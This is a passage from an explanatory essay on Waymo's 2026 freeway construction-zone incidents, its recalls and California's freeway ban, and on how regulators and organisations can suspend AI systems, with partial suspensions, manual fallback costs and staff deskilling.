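Waymo had a similar failure on freeways, but this time a regulator could stop the cars. In April 2026 six of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix, and on 18 May seven more drove between cones into closed lanes near San Francisco. Waymo itself restricted freeway driving after each group of incidents. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the behaviour to software that either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding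 other freeway hazards. As with the school buses, a sensible rule had overridden a more important one.

Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles, began updating them on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June. But between 1 October and 6 November, its cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times, according to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*. On 5 November, three cars drove into an active construction zone near Burlingame, California. The next day, a car tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway.

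*Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese report in Tiền Phong on the recall filings, adds that Waymo narrowed the conditions for freeway driving on 6 November and that three more cars entered a construction zone on 9 November. Limiting where a car may drive is often the safest quick repair, but the limits also need testing. For example, a limit based on a list of planned roadworks would fail at a closure missing from the list.

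On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the DMV found an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. The ban covers driverless testing as well as rides and lasts until Waymo shows that its corrections work. Waymo's evidence must cover how the cars detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (CBS News, 2026). Waymo, which reported no injuries or collisions in the construction zones, also stopped freeway rides in its other markets.

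On 19 November, Waymo filed a recall of 4,488 vehicles over a problem with closed lanes. Its engineers are still working on the remedy, so the cars are staying off freeways for now. Waymo used the same kind of stopgap in the spring, when its cars drove into flooded roads. According to NHTSA (2026), it tightened the weather limits and updated its maps while it developed a repair.

For a second recall filed that day, the update came first. In May a Waymo car correctly stopped for a police officer who was directing traffic. Passing vehicles then blocked its view of the officer, and it drove on and collided with another vehicle. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) reports that Waymo completed the update on 6 November, six months after the crash and two weeks before the public learned of the recall.

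### Who can stop a system, and on what evidence

California stopped Waymo's freeway driving five days after the second November incident, without waiting for an injury. In Austin, all of Waymo's cars stayed on the road after more than 20 school-bus violations. The responses differed mainly because the authorities had different powers. Waymo needs a permit from California to operate, and *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) explains that the DMV imposed the ban by changing that permit. The Austin school district had the best evidence because it owned the cameras, but it could only ask Waymo to act. NHTSA can press for a nationwide recall, but it generally has to investigate and establish a defect first. It opened its second school-bus investigation almost 13 months after the first.

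Acting on incidents without injuries was right in both cases. If a construction worker or a child escapes injury only because they happened to be standing elsewhere, that doesn't show the car is safe. The DMV's strongest ground for acting was that the cars had done the same thing in May and did it again after Waymo corrected it, which made another assurance from the company less credible than the first.

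Operators and regulators in other sectors have similar powers but seldom such clear evidence. A hospital can switch off a mammography tool at once, and the FDA can seek a recall of the product everywhere. Under the EU AI Act, a deployer that has reason to think a high-risk system endangers people's health, safety or rights must suspend it and inform the developer and the authorities. Authorities can also order a system off the market. US bank and insurance regulators can order a company to stop, but an insurance department would first have to learn that a claims tool was ending care too early.

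People inside the organisation will usually notice problems first, so they need to decide in advance what will make them act. A lender might send all applications to loan officers if early missed payments exceed the forecast by 50%. The health insurer's chief medical officer might suspend the stop-date tool if outside doctors find more than 5 wrong decisions in 100, or immediately if the software ends a payment without a nurse's approval.

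A suspension can cover only part of a system's use. The Austin district asked for a suspension of about eight hours on school days, and California barred the vehicles only from freeways. The insurer could likewise switch off its tool only for rural patients. Partial suspensions are less disruptive, so people are more willing to order them early.

### The cost of going back to manual work

How quickly an organization suspends a system depends partly on whether people or another system can do the same work. Suppose a lender receives 400 online applications a day and a loan officer needs 20 minutes for each. Without its scorecard, the lender would need 19 officers, and it probably doesn't employ that many. It could go back to an older scorecard instead, if it has kept one working and the fault isn't in the data that both scorecards use.

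A health insurer can manage more easily without the tool, because the law already requires a clinician to review denials. If a nurse takes 12 minutes to review a file with the tool and 18 without it, the insurer needs 50% more nurses. While it finds them, it can keep paying for care, which costs money but harms no patient. A motor insurer can wait for the garage's estimate.

In radiology, the effect of losing an AI system depends on what it replaced. A screening service that used AI to replace most second readings, as in the MASAI trial, and then cut its staff would quickly fall behind. An American clinic where one radiologist reads each image anyway could keep its appointments without the AI.

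Running a driverless taxi service manually would require a driver in every car. No operator keeps thousands of drivers on standby, so a full suspension stops the service. Passengers can take other taxis, but the company loses nearly all its income. It therefore has a strong reason to argue that a fault isn't serious enough to justify a suspension, which is one more reason to leave that decision to someone else.

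People may also lose the skills they need to work without the system. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced it. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28% of patients before and 22% after. The study was not randomised, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the drop. An organisation can test how well its staff work without the tool by switching it off for one day every few months and counting the cases left unfinished at the end of the day.
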